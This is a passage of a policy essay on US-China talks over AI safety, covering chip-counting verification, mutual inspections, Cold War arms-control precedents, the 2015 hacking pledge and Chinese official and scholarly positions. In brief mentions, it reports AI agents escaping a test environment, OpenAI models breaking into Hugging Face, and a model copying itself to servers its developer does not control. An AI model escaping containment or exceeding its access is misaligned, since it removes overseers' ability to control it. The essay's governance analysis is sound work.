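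Goldstein and Salib do not explain how the two governments would get from their present relations to a joint company. The merger also would not fully solve the problem of secrecy. Either country could take everything the joint laboratory learned, add its own improvements and run the better model in secret. To rule that out, inspectors would have to look for hidden projects, as they would under a pause.

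### How each would check the other

Most of the plans depend on counting chips. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized chips, which a handful of companies make. The chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could compare the manufacturers' production and sales records with what each country had declared, then use satellite images and electricity consumption to look for anything undeclared.

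Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The governments would move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side could send auditors. The monitoring equipment would take another one to two years to develop. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, with at most one percent added to the price of each new data centre.

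Undetected chips are a bigger problem than their percentage suggests. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal, could probably obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is equal to about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of a weaker version of the H100. The defence of Plan A is therefore that a secret project could not keep up with the much larger open ones. That is plausible as long as progress depends mainly on computing power, but 1.5 million chips might be enough to keep up if somebody found a far more efficient way to train models.

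Critics pressed this point when the plan appeared. Its supporters replied that the plan also slows research on algorithms. They were reluctant to ban researchers from sharing ideas, partly because a ban would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

Another approach is to have American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, as Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. The inspectors would have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of computer use, and could question staff. They could then enforce rules that cannot be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Companies already record much of this information, so Choussat and Khoja think inspections could begin without new technology. Amodei's outside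 evaluators would have similar access but would come from independent organizations such as METR, which tests AI models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks.

Inspections would expose each country's trade secrets to its main rival. Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and governments can bribe staff or hack networks. That may be true, but both governments are trying to reduce such leaks, so this argument is unlikely to persuade them to let in foreign inspectors. Inspections could also spread dangerous knowledge. If an inspector saw a method for building superintelligence on modest hardware, both governments would know it, and either could use it in secret. A participant in the Plan A discussion raised this objection to a similar scheme, and it applies equally here.

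### Why advocates want to start before a crisis

Few of these advocates expect Washington to sign such a deal in the current political climate. They expect a shock to change that, perhaps a serious accident or a sudden wave of unemployment, and they want the preparations finished by then. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* describes a hypothetical emergency meeting with the president. Officials would not have several years to build an agency that understands AI verification, so they would use whatever plans and people they already had.

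One reason to begin talks early is the time needed to develop monitoring technology. If that takes one to two years, a government that orders the technology after the shock will have to choose between a pause it cannot fully verify and no pause. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, therefore recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for periods of very rapid progress. These preparations would make a slowdown possible without committing either government to one.

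Engineers from the two countries would also have to learn to trust each other's instruments. Brundage and Werner point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they had argued since then about whether they could measure compliance. They ratified the treaty in 1990, after the experiment. In an equivalent for AI, teams from both countries might monitor the same small training run and compare readings. This would reveal little about either country's best models and would let the people who would later have to settle disputes meet each other.

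Negotiators would also need time to agree on definitions. In 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets if the intent was to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement was short-lived, and Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, notes that neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A pause on "training" could fail in a similar way. Negotiators would have to decide whether it covers small adjustments to an existing model, or the use of a model to produce training data for its successor. Each country's companies would have an interest in the answer, and the two sides could agree on it more easily before anybody had been accused of cheating.

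*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects joint statements by prominent Chinese and Western researchers. In one, researchers called for "clear red lines" that would require developers to immediately shut down a system and every copy of it. Governments would still have to turn such lines into tests that an inspector could apply.

### Lessons from warships and reactors

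Cold War history offers a modest model and an ambitious one. The modest one is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and several had collided. The agreement barred captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and required them to use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together. The two navies met regularly to go over complaints. Neither had to give up any ships, and naval officers who understood each other's work ran the talks.

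The agreement is an attractive model for AI because rivals accepted binding rules of conduct while they continued to compete. It fits AI poorly in other ways. Both crews could see a near-collision, but an AI company might be the only witness to a model escaping from a test. Captains also obeyed the navy that had signed the agreement, whereas an AI incident may begin with a private company, criminals using a published model, or a model acting without instructions. Timing is also a concern, because about four years passed between the first American proposal and the signing.

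International nuclear safeguards are the more ambitious model. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check the accounts of this material, take measurements, and install seals and cameras. The blog Continuations argues that this system translates reasonably well to AI, with the largest data centres taking the place of declared nuclear sites.

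AI models are much harder to control than plutonium, even though the data centres that produce them are large and hard to hide. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and the amount needed for a bomb stays roughly the same from year to year. A thief can copy a model's weights onto a few drives, and better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The same chips can serve a hospital and train a forbidden model on the same day. Inspectors may also struggle to understand what they find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* warns that systems which rewrite their own algorithms could become unreadable to the people running them. Even nuclear safeguards have missed things. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been pursuing a bomb partly at undeclared sites.

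There is also a political difference, which may matter more than the technical ones. The treaty recognizes the United States and China as nuclear powers, so it does not require either to place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. Safeguards mainly check countries that have agreed not to build nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to bind the two countries that lead in AI. The closer precedent is the one Choussat and Khoja use, in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Those two countries had arsenals of similar size.

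### Limits from behind

Kimmel's main objection to Plan A starts from that point. China is trying to catch up in AI, and it may see a proposal to declare its computing power and pause training as a covert way to contain its rise. It is also reluctant to offer the openness that arms control requires. Kimmel thinks the better nuclear parallel is China today, which appears to be racing to match the American arsenal instead of negotiating limits "from 'behind'". He supports talks and hopes that exchanging information will lay a foundation for more, but he thinks a treaty is unlikely in the near term. The former US negotiators he polled also doubted that talks would make progress on most subjects.

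The strength of Kimmel's objection depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power for AI and China has 40. A freeze at present levels would preserve the gap of 60 while it lasted. A common ceiling of 100 would stop the United States from adding more but let China catch up. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would give both countries the same model and about the same computing power to run it from the start. The objection is therefore strongest against a pause like Plan A's, which would stop both the leader and the follower from training better models, and weakest against the joint laboratory.

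The terms that would reassure Beijing are the ones Washington would like least. An equal split of computing power, for example, would require the United States to abandon its chip controls. Amodei promises instead that pacing can provide more time without sacrificing the American lead. Anthropic argued earlier in 2026 that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States tightens export controls and defends its advantage in computing power. A Chinese official who already suspected the United States of trying to contain China could quote both statements as proof.

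The advocates' best reply is that China would be protecting itself by accepting an agreement. Like the supporters of modest talks, Choussat and Khoja start from the dangers that both countries share. They argue that if the United States slowed its own companies first and offered mutual inspections, China would have a strong incentive to accept. They add that a country that refused would struggle to protect its projects from theft and sabotage. The sabotage point is weaker, because a threat of sabotage would confirm the suspicion that Brundage and Werner want their assurance to remove.

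Advocates of a binding agreement have some historical support. When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand, so China has been willing to accept a limit while behind. But it finished a last series of tests before signing, and by then it had a working arsenal. Under a pause in AI training by 2029, China would have to stop while it was still trying to catch up.

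## The case against talks

Several Americans who doubt that Beijing would accept or keep to such limits have dealt with it as officials. Chris McGuire led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he predicts that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He would still allow a dialogue, provided it covers only safety and leaves out export controls.

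Others reject any deal with China, though governments can hold talks without making one. "I don't think there's a deal with China that makes sense," Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, told Fox News in late 2023. Gordon Chang of the Gatestone Institute feared "another unenforceable agreement", under which the United States would give up using AI to aim conventional weapons.

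### Playing for time

McGuire thinks China's leaders worry mainly about falling further behind the United States, and much less about terrorists with dangerous models. He says they treat American eagerness to talk as a chance to extract concessions. His main evidence is that the Chinese delegation complained about chip controls at the Geneva talks in 2024.

Seth Center, a former State Department official who headed the US delegation in the earlier talks, says in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) that China's scripted diplomacy "does not work for a novel and fluid issue like AI". Other American veterans of the talks say it is hard to get Chinese delegates who have the authority to negotiate rather than just repeat prepared points. Before Xi's September visit, American officials wanted a joint working group of technical officials with that authority, but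 they got an item on the agenda of a trade meeting instead.

McGuire traces this conduct to Chinese military thinking. Leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. McGuire writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing of substance before that crisis, but had a hotline and a partial test ban nine months after it. This slightly overstates the change, because both countries had signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which bans nuclear explosions on the continent, although neither gave up much by doing so.

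Chips explain less of Beijing's behaviour than they did in 2024. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that in September Chinese customs was still blocking Nvidia H200 chips that Washington had licensed for about ten Chinese companies, and that the US trade representative said chip controls had not come up at the May summit. An adviser to the Chinese government suggested that Beijing may no longer need to link AI talks to chips, because Chinese laboratories have done well since April. But Xi did ask for looser controls in September. China is also not the only side that has delayed. Trump wanted to leave AI as it was, and neither government has explained the missing November session.

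Even if McGuire is right about Beijing's motives, slow talks harm the United States only if it holds back in some way while they continue. A meeting every six months takes up some officials' time. Pausing training until negotiations ended would do much more harm, and would give a government that wanted to catch up a strong reason to prolong them. The risk of delay is therefore a serious argument against negotiating limits, but a weak one against exchanging test methods unless officials start softening other policies to keep the meetings going.

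McGuire would combine narrow talks with "maximum pressure". He would close the loopholes in chip controls and extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, because he thinks China will bargain seriously only when it has given up hope of catching up. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, thinks the pressure is already sufficient. He wrote in the conservative outlet Townhall (2026) during the May summit that the Geneva talks produced nothing "because there was no leverage", and that there is now. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group expects pressure to backfire. In a reply to Anthropic, which also favours tighter controls, he argued that publicly describing China's progress as the result of theft and loopholes would make technical talks harder, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*.

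### What "safe" and "controllable" mean

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. When Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", an American engineer might have taken that to mean a model that obeys its operators. Chinese officials also use the phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off or spy through. In 2014 China's banking regulator used the phrase in rules that would have pushed banks away from foreign equipment. Kimmel favours talks, but he concedes that an agreement whose terms the two countries define differently "carries little weight".

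An essay by Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, published on 13 September 2026, eleven days before the Washington summit, shows how far apart the two sides' definitions can be. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Chen accused "hostile forces" of spreading political rumours with AI-generated content, and warned that "certain countries" could now mass-produce cyber weapons with American models. An American negotiator could discuss the cyber weapons, but would see helping to suppress political rumours as helping with censorship. Xi's speeches raise a similar problem. He wants AI under human control, but he also objects to "overstretching the national security concept", as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. By this, Beijing means American blacklists and export controls.

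Chinese and American vocabularies on AI safety are closest in meaning on runaway AI. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped a test environment. American safety researchers would mean much the same by those words.

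Sceptics are right that a text relying on adjectives such as "safe" and "controllable" would be nearly worthless. Negotiators can avoid this problem by naming events, such as a model copying itself to a server that its developer does not control. Both sides could recognize that event without agreeing on what "safe" means. The argument about definitions is, if anything, a reason for some contact, since an American official can hardly find out what a Chinese counterpart means by "controllable" without asking.

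### The 2015 promise on hacking

Sceptics are most confident that an agreement could not be enforced. McGuire writes that any AI agreement "would be impossible to verify" and that China would be unlikely to abide by it. Chang told Fox News that checking compliance would require each country to monitor the other's military software, which neither would allow. The agreement on commercial hacking that Xi and Obama announced in September 2015, which Kimmel calls short-lived, is one test of this argument.

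According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Each would answer the other's requests for help with investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review those responses, and a hotline would handle disputes over the requests. The deal did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies. It provided for no inspectors or penalties and did not define what would count as proof.

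The US made its threats outside the text of the deal. In May 2014 the Justice Department had charged five PLA officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and nine days before the deal he warned that he was ready to take "countervailing actions". In *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, a briefing for Congress, Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) wrote that the pledge appeared to be the first time China had accepted Washington's distinction between spying for security and spying for profit. They also noted a concern that the pledge might not reflect the PLA's intentions.

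The best public count of what followed comes from the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 suspected Chinese groups from early 2013 to mid-2016. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them on networks in the United States. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), activity peaked at just over 70 intrusions a month in September 2013 and had fallen to 10 by the start of September 2015. Intrusions had therefore fallen by about 85 percent before the two presidents reached an agreement.

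Intrusions remained far below their peak after the deal, but they did not stop. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of them gathered data on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to steal it. FireEye could see only some of the intrusions, mostly those against its own customers, but the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA also said in 2016 that they were seeing less hacking from China.

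Experts drew opposite conclusions from this. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), citing American security executives and government advisers, reported that China "appears to be abiding" by its pledge. John Carlin, then a senior Justice Department official, credited a mix of indictments, sanctions and diplomacy, including the deal. Jason Healey of Columbia University thought the drop was worth celebrating whatever its cause, because China's conduct had become "much less escalatory".

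Sceptics argue that China changed course before the agreement. FireEye's Daniel McWhorter said China could accept the agreement because it "had already changed direction". James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributed the change to Xi's efforts to modernize the PLA and root out corruption, since some army hackers had probably been selling secrets on the side. Chinese spies may also have become better at hiding. Segal (2016) warned in *Cyber Week in Review* that FireEye's report did not prove the deal was working.

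The later record is worse for China, though it is also disputed. In 2018 the US trade representative's office found that China was still conducting and supporting intrusions into American companies to access their trade secrets. The State Department quoted this finding in Inside Cybersecurity while defending the 2015 commitments. That December the deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, announced charges against Chinese hackers and said their alleged activity "violates the commitment" of 2015 (Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). He mentioned three other recent cases involving a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whereas the 2014 charges had named army officers. A commentary in The Strategist, an Australian security publication, called the trade office's evidence of theft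 since 2015 "rather limited" because most of its cases predated the deal.

Outsiders could not settle the argument because the promise depended on intent. FireEye explains that a stolen design for navigation equipment could serve the armed forces, a state-owned exporter or both, and that nobody can tell which without seeing how the thief uses it. The 2014 indictment had the same problem. It implied that army hackers had passed a solar panel maker's files to a Chinese competitor, but some 400 Chinese firms fitted the description. A government accused of cheating could always say it was spying for its own security, which the deal allowed.

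This case therefore gives the sceptics considerable support. The written promise did not cause most of the improvement, and by 2018 American officials thought China had broken it. An AI agreement would be harder to police in one respect, because a hacked company can find traces of the break-in on its own computers, while a forbidden training run in a Chinese data centre would leave no traces in America. But the case does not show that China ignores pressure, or that every promise must fail as this one did. Negotiators who learned from it would write terms about actions, such as how much computing power a training run uses, rather than motives.

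McGuire also weakens his claim that verification is impossible. He expects China would comply with a future agreement if the American lead grew, because it would "fear detection" by superior American models. If better AI would let Washington detect violations, verification is difficult but may become easier. He does not explain how the models would detect them.

None of this applies to talks that involve no promises, since China cannot break an agreement it has not made. MacCarthy and Schonander want talks of this kind, a "non-negotiated exchange" of technical practice. The 2015 deal supports the distinction between talks and promises. A year later, officials from both countries were still meeting several times a year, and Suzanne Spaulding of the Department of Homeland Security said her side used every conversation to tell the Chinese that it was watching.

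### Respectability for a rival

Opponents also complain that talks make China look like a responsible power while its companies copy American models and give the results away. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and the NSA accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is normal in the industry. In FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), Jack Burnham calls it theft and says the resulting models undercut the originals because many are cheaper or free.

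The concern has strong support in Congress. On 20 November John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and another committee chairman released a joint investigation, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The title describes a commercial threat. Chang had linked that kind of threat to diplomacy in 2023, arguing that once the two governments reached an agreement, companies would say it was safe to cooperate with China, and technology would flow there. Beijing also cares about its standing outside the United States. In July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, and regular meetings with Washington would help it present itself as one of two powers that set the rules.

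Unlike the enforcement argument, this one applies to any official contact, since a photograph of two ministers shaking hands confers some respectability even if they agree on nothing. The allegation by American officials that China sends spies to unofficial meetings also applies whether or not the two sides agree on anything. There is little evidence, though, that talks have muted criticism. The FBI and the NSA made their accusation twelve days before the New York session, and the session went ahead. Moolenaar's investigation came out on the day Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Businesses that adopt a free Chinese model probably care more about its price than about diplomacy.

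Refusing to meet would not remove the published models from people's computers either. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, argued in November that the Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do. McGuire himself accepts that both countries have an interest in preventing the release of models with certain dangerous abilities.

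### Trump's objection

In September 2026, President Trump opposed new limits on AI because he thought they would make the United States lose its lead; doubts about China's honesty played little part. When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, Trump answered that America was ahead and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins". Two days later he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). On the day of the summit he named the Department of Justice as the guardrail. The department enforces existing law, so the posts amount to a claim that existing law, under a capable president, is enough. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described his position as a case for "unfettered development".

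The hacking case gives this view some support. FireEye's count began to fall in the middle of 2014, around the time of the first indictments, and the company lists pressure from the US government among the causes. But prosecutors act after the damage is done, and they need a defendant they can reach. If a model escapes from a test by accident, there may be no criminal to charge, and no American court can recall weights that a company in Hangzhou has published. Trump's own administration went beyond prosecution in June, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its strongest models.

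His objection is strong against a pause that only American companies would observe, and it would also apply to a joint pause if China cheated. It hardly applies to warning of an incident or comparing test methods, because neither slows anyone down. That may be why the White House could announce the new dialogue and the incident channel the night after Trump's post about the Department of Justice. Bessent even sees the American lead as the reason talks are possible. He told CNBC in May that he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead.

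## How Chinese officials and scholars see the talks

Chinese officials describe the talks as a meeting of equals and do not credit the United States with leading them. When the foreign ministry announced the dialogue in May 2026, it called China and the United States "two major AI powers" that needed to work together on AI's "development and governance". The statement appears in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a review of the summit by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. Chinese scholars have been more specific than the ministry about what the talks should do, and at least one has criticized Beijing's preparation for them.

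### Official statements and their weight

Xi's speeches are the most authoritative source. Party writers treat them as instructions, and ministries build their own statements from his wording. Foreign ministry accounts of summits come next, because they record positions the government will stand by to another government. An ambassador also speaks for the government, but a remark in an interview commits it to less. An essay in a Party journal shows which arguments senior editors find acceptable, and it may prepare readers for a new policy without announcing one. Scholars do not speak for the government, though AI Safety China notes that they help shape the domestic debate. They also write under censorship. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet of that debate to "control, not consent", so silence may not mean agreement.

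Xi's standard formula is that AI must stay "always under human control". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he urged all countries to ensure this through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In November, according to Caixin, he called on China and the United States in particular to keep AI under human control. Chinese officials can now cite the phrase when they propose a rule or a joint project, but they still have to work out what to propose.

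In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asks whose control Xi means. Lee points to the September essay by Chen Yixin, the intelligence chief, which listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, and better monitoring. He would presumably consider a model out of control if it produced political rumours, even if it was faithfully following its user's instructions.

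According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the September talks in Washington, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). The ministry also quoted Trump as saying that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. He may well have said both things, but the ministry chose which of his remarks to publish, and the White House had published no account of its own by the next morning. Such accounts are therefore better evidence of what Beijing wants on the record than of what an American president has agreed to.

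Before the May summit, Ambassador Xie Feng made his remark about checking the brakes and called for a "race to the top" on safety. When Amodei proposed a slower pace of development in September, the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", Lee writes. The official position is broadly that AI development should continue, with control and talks about risk, and Beijing has not asked anybody to slow down.

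### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the global governance of AI under the pen name Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI improving itself faster and faster, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and could even threaten human survival.

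According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post gives two reasons for caution: some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

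Earlier pieces from the same publisher make the warning more striking. In June its magazine *Hongqi Wengao* ran an article in which Yang Jianlei (2026) called AI a tool and wrote that panic about machines replacing people was a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgement. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk, and blamed the accident partly on America's low attention to safety. The November warning appeared in the print journal rather than on the website, and its writer did not present the danger as mainly an American failing. The three pieces have different authors and address somewhat different fears, so they do not show that any one person changed his mind.

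The warning is one sentence in a long essay, in a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then complains about export controls and the unequal distribution of AI, and proposes that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on flood forecasts would not address the risk of a model with its own goals. Qing Yuan comes closer to the American agenda in saying that countries' incompatible rules for reporting software flaws delayed the response to faults in widely used open models in 2026, and that a single defect harmed companies in dozens of countries.

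On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the part of the essay that describes the dangers, including the sentence about human survival. The editors were evidently comfortable with that sentence, though they did not single it out. Chinese officials and scholars can now probably raise the risk of extinction without seeming eccentric or disloyal. An American negotiator could also quote the sentence to Chinese counterparts.

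### What the scholars propose

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua expects the rivalry to continue and looks for cooperation that can survive it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) sorts the risks into misuse by criminals and terrorists, malfunctioning models, and wider effects on society. She would begin with misuse. The two governments could name kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of AI-assisted cyber operations that both consider unacceptable. For malfunctions, she wants a joint technical group to meet regularly and compare testing and release practices. She considers children's safety, jobs and education the least politically sensitive topics, so the governments could easily show goodwill there.

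Both governments would have to give something up to meet her conditions. Washington would avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session, and researchers from both countries could take part without fearing trouble when they next applied to travel. She also criticizes Beijing for calling for substantive talks without publishing a clear agenda, which has left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. She wrote this on 3 September, before the New York session. The list that Yuyuan Tantian published after the Washington summit partly fills this gap, but its source is an unnamed participant.

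Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants detailed rules to back the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons and more nuclear powers to join it. He would also bring it into the United Nations and have China and the United States agree on "red lines". These aims may conflict, because detailed rules would require governments to discuss some of their most secret systems, which is hard between two governments and harder among five. In September Sun turned to more immediate questions, suggesting in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that the leaders' meetings could settle which departments were responsible and which incidents required a notification. Zhou Bo, also of Tsinghua, was content with less: "As long as China and the US are talking, that's a good thing."

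Cai Cuihong, deputy director of the Fudan centre, sets three conditions for cooperation, which AI Safety China summarizes:

- **Reciprocity.** Both countries would exchange information on incidents, test methods and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US".
- **Bounded scope.** The talks would keep to high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command. Governments would not use AI security as a general excuse to restrict civilian AI, open models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.
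- **Openness.** A few technological powers would not turn AI governance into a closed club, and developing countries would have a part in it.

Many American supporters of modest talks could accept reciprocity and a narrow agenda. Openness is harder to accept, because Kratsios has said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, has a different view of who should lead. Its essay of 13 May, the day Trump's visit began, argued that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to move the world towards an effective framework. The essay warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and cited Mythos as a sign of how fast AI's abilities were growing. It presented these points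 under the heading of "constructive strategic stability".

In nuclear strategy, stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Chinese writers use the term more broadly, for a relationship in which competition continues but no single dispute causes the rest to break down. Xi and Trump adopted nearly the same phrase for the whole relationship that week, so the CICIR paper was probably close to the official line. Xi was still using the phrase in November, when the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for such a relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

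### Safety as a pretext, and terms set in Washington

Many Chinese writers suspect that Americans use talk of safety to deny China technology. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai argues that three US administrations have differed in emphasis but shared the premise that China is America's most important competitor in AI. In the centre's history of the dispute, the first Trump administration put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled technology without a licence. Biden then tightened controls on a narrow range of advanced technologies, and the second Trump administration reportedly considered banning Chinese language models. In *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026), People's Daily Online accused some US institutions, companies and politicians of smearing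 Chinese AI even after the presidents had agreed to talk.

A security measure in one country can look like a threat in the other, as with the US conditions on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. US licences reportedly let each approved Chinese company buy up to 75,000 of the chips. US rules required Nvidia to pay the government a share of the revenue and to route the chips through the United States for testing. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance writes that these conditions increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. It calls progress on chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue.

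The word "pretext" fits only some of this. US officials often say openly that they want to stay ahead, so they don't need a safety argument to hide it. After the May summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it". The Chinese complaint is stronger where Americans themselves link safety and competition, as Anthropic did when it argued that tighter chip controls would make safety talks more likely to succeed. The timing of export controls adds to the suspicion. On 24 November, with the promised dialogue session still not announced, Caixin reported that Washington had added several Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, one of them connected to Alibaba. Xiao had advised against this kind of step, although there is no evidence that it delayed the session.

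Chinese critics also complain that the United States would write the rules alone. Their best evidence is Bessent's statement in May that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese delegate could reasonably doubt that much was left to negotiate. The complaint would be more persuasive if Beijing had put forward a detailed proposal and Washington had ignored it.

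### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has responded to American rule-making by involving more countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Founding members include China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. The organization is based in Shanghai, and its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

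Xi presented WAICO as a response to the Global South, mainly developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said. The grievance behind this is real, because countries that will live with the effects of AI have little say over the companies building it. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries hold 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital.

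WAICO cannot replace talks with Washington. The United States is not a founding member, and Trump told the UN in September that it would reject any global mechanism to control AI. Of the founders Xinhua names, only China builds frontier models. The organization could spread training, cheap models and common standards, but it has no power over the most capable American systems. Neither China nor the United States would want to tell 28 other governments about a dangerous flaw in a leading model before it was fixed. Qing Yuan, who favours wide forums, concedes that multilateral standards often take years to negotiate and that the UN has struggled to coordinate the work.

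The two efforts may also hinder each other. Some in Washington see WAICO as China's reply to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chip and AI supply chains, and Xiao says this has strengthened the sense that the two countries are building rival institutions. If Chinese officials sought WAICO's endorsement for an understanding reached with the Americans, they would confirm Kratsios's fear of a drift towards global governance. The two presidents still disagreed on this at the November summit, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

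### Concern, chips or standing

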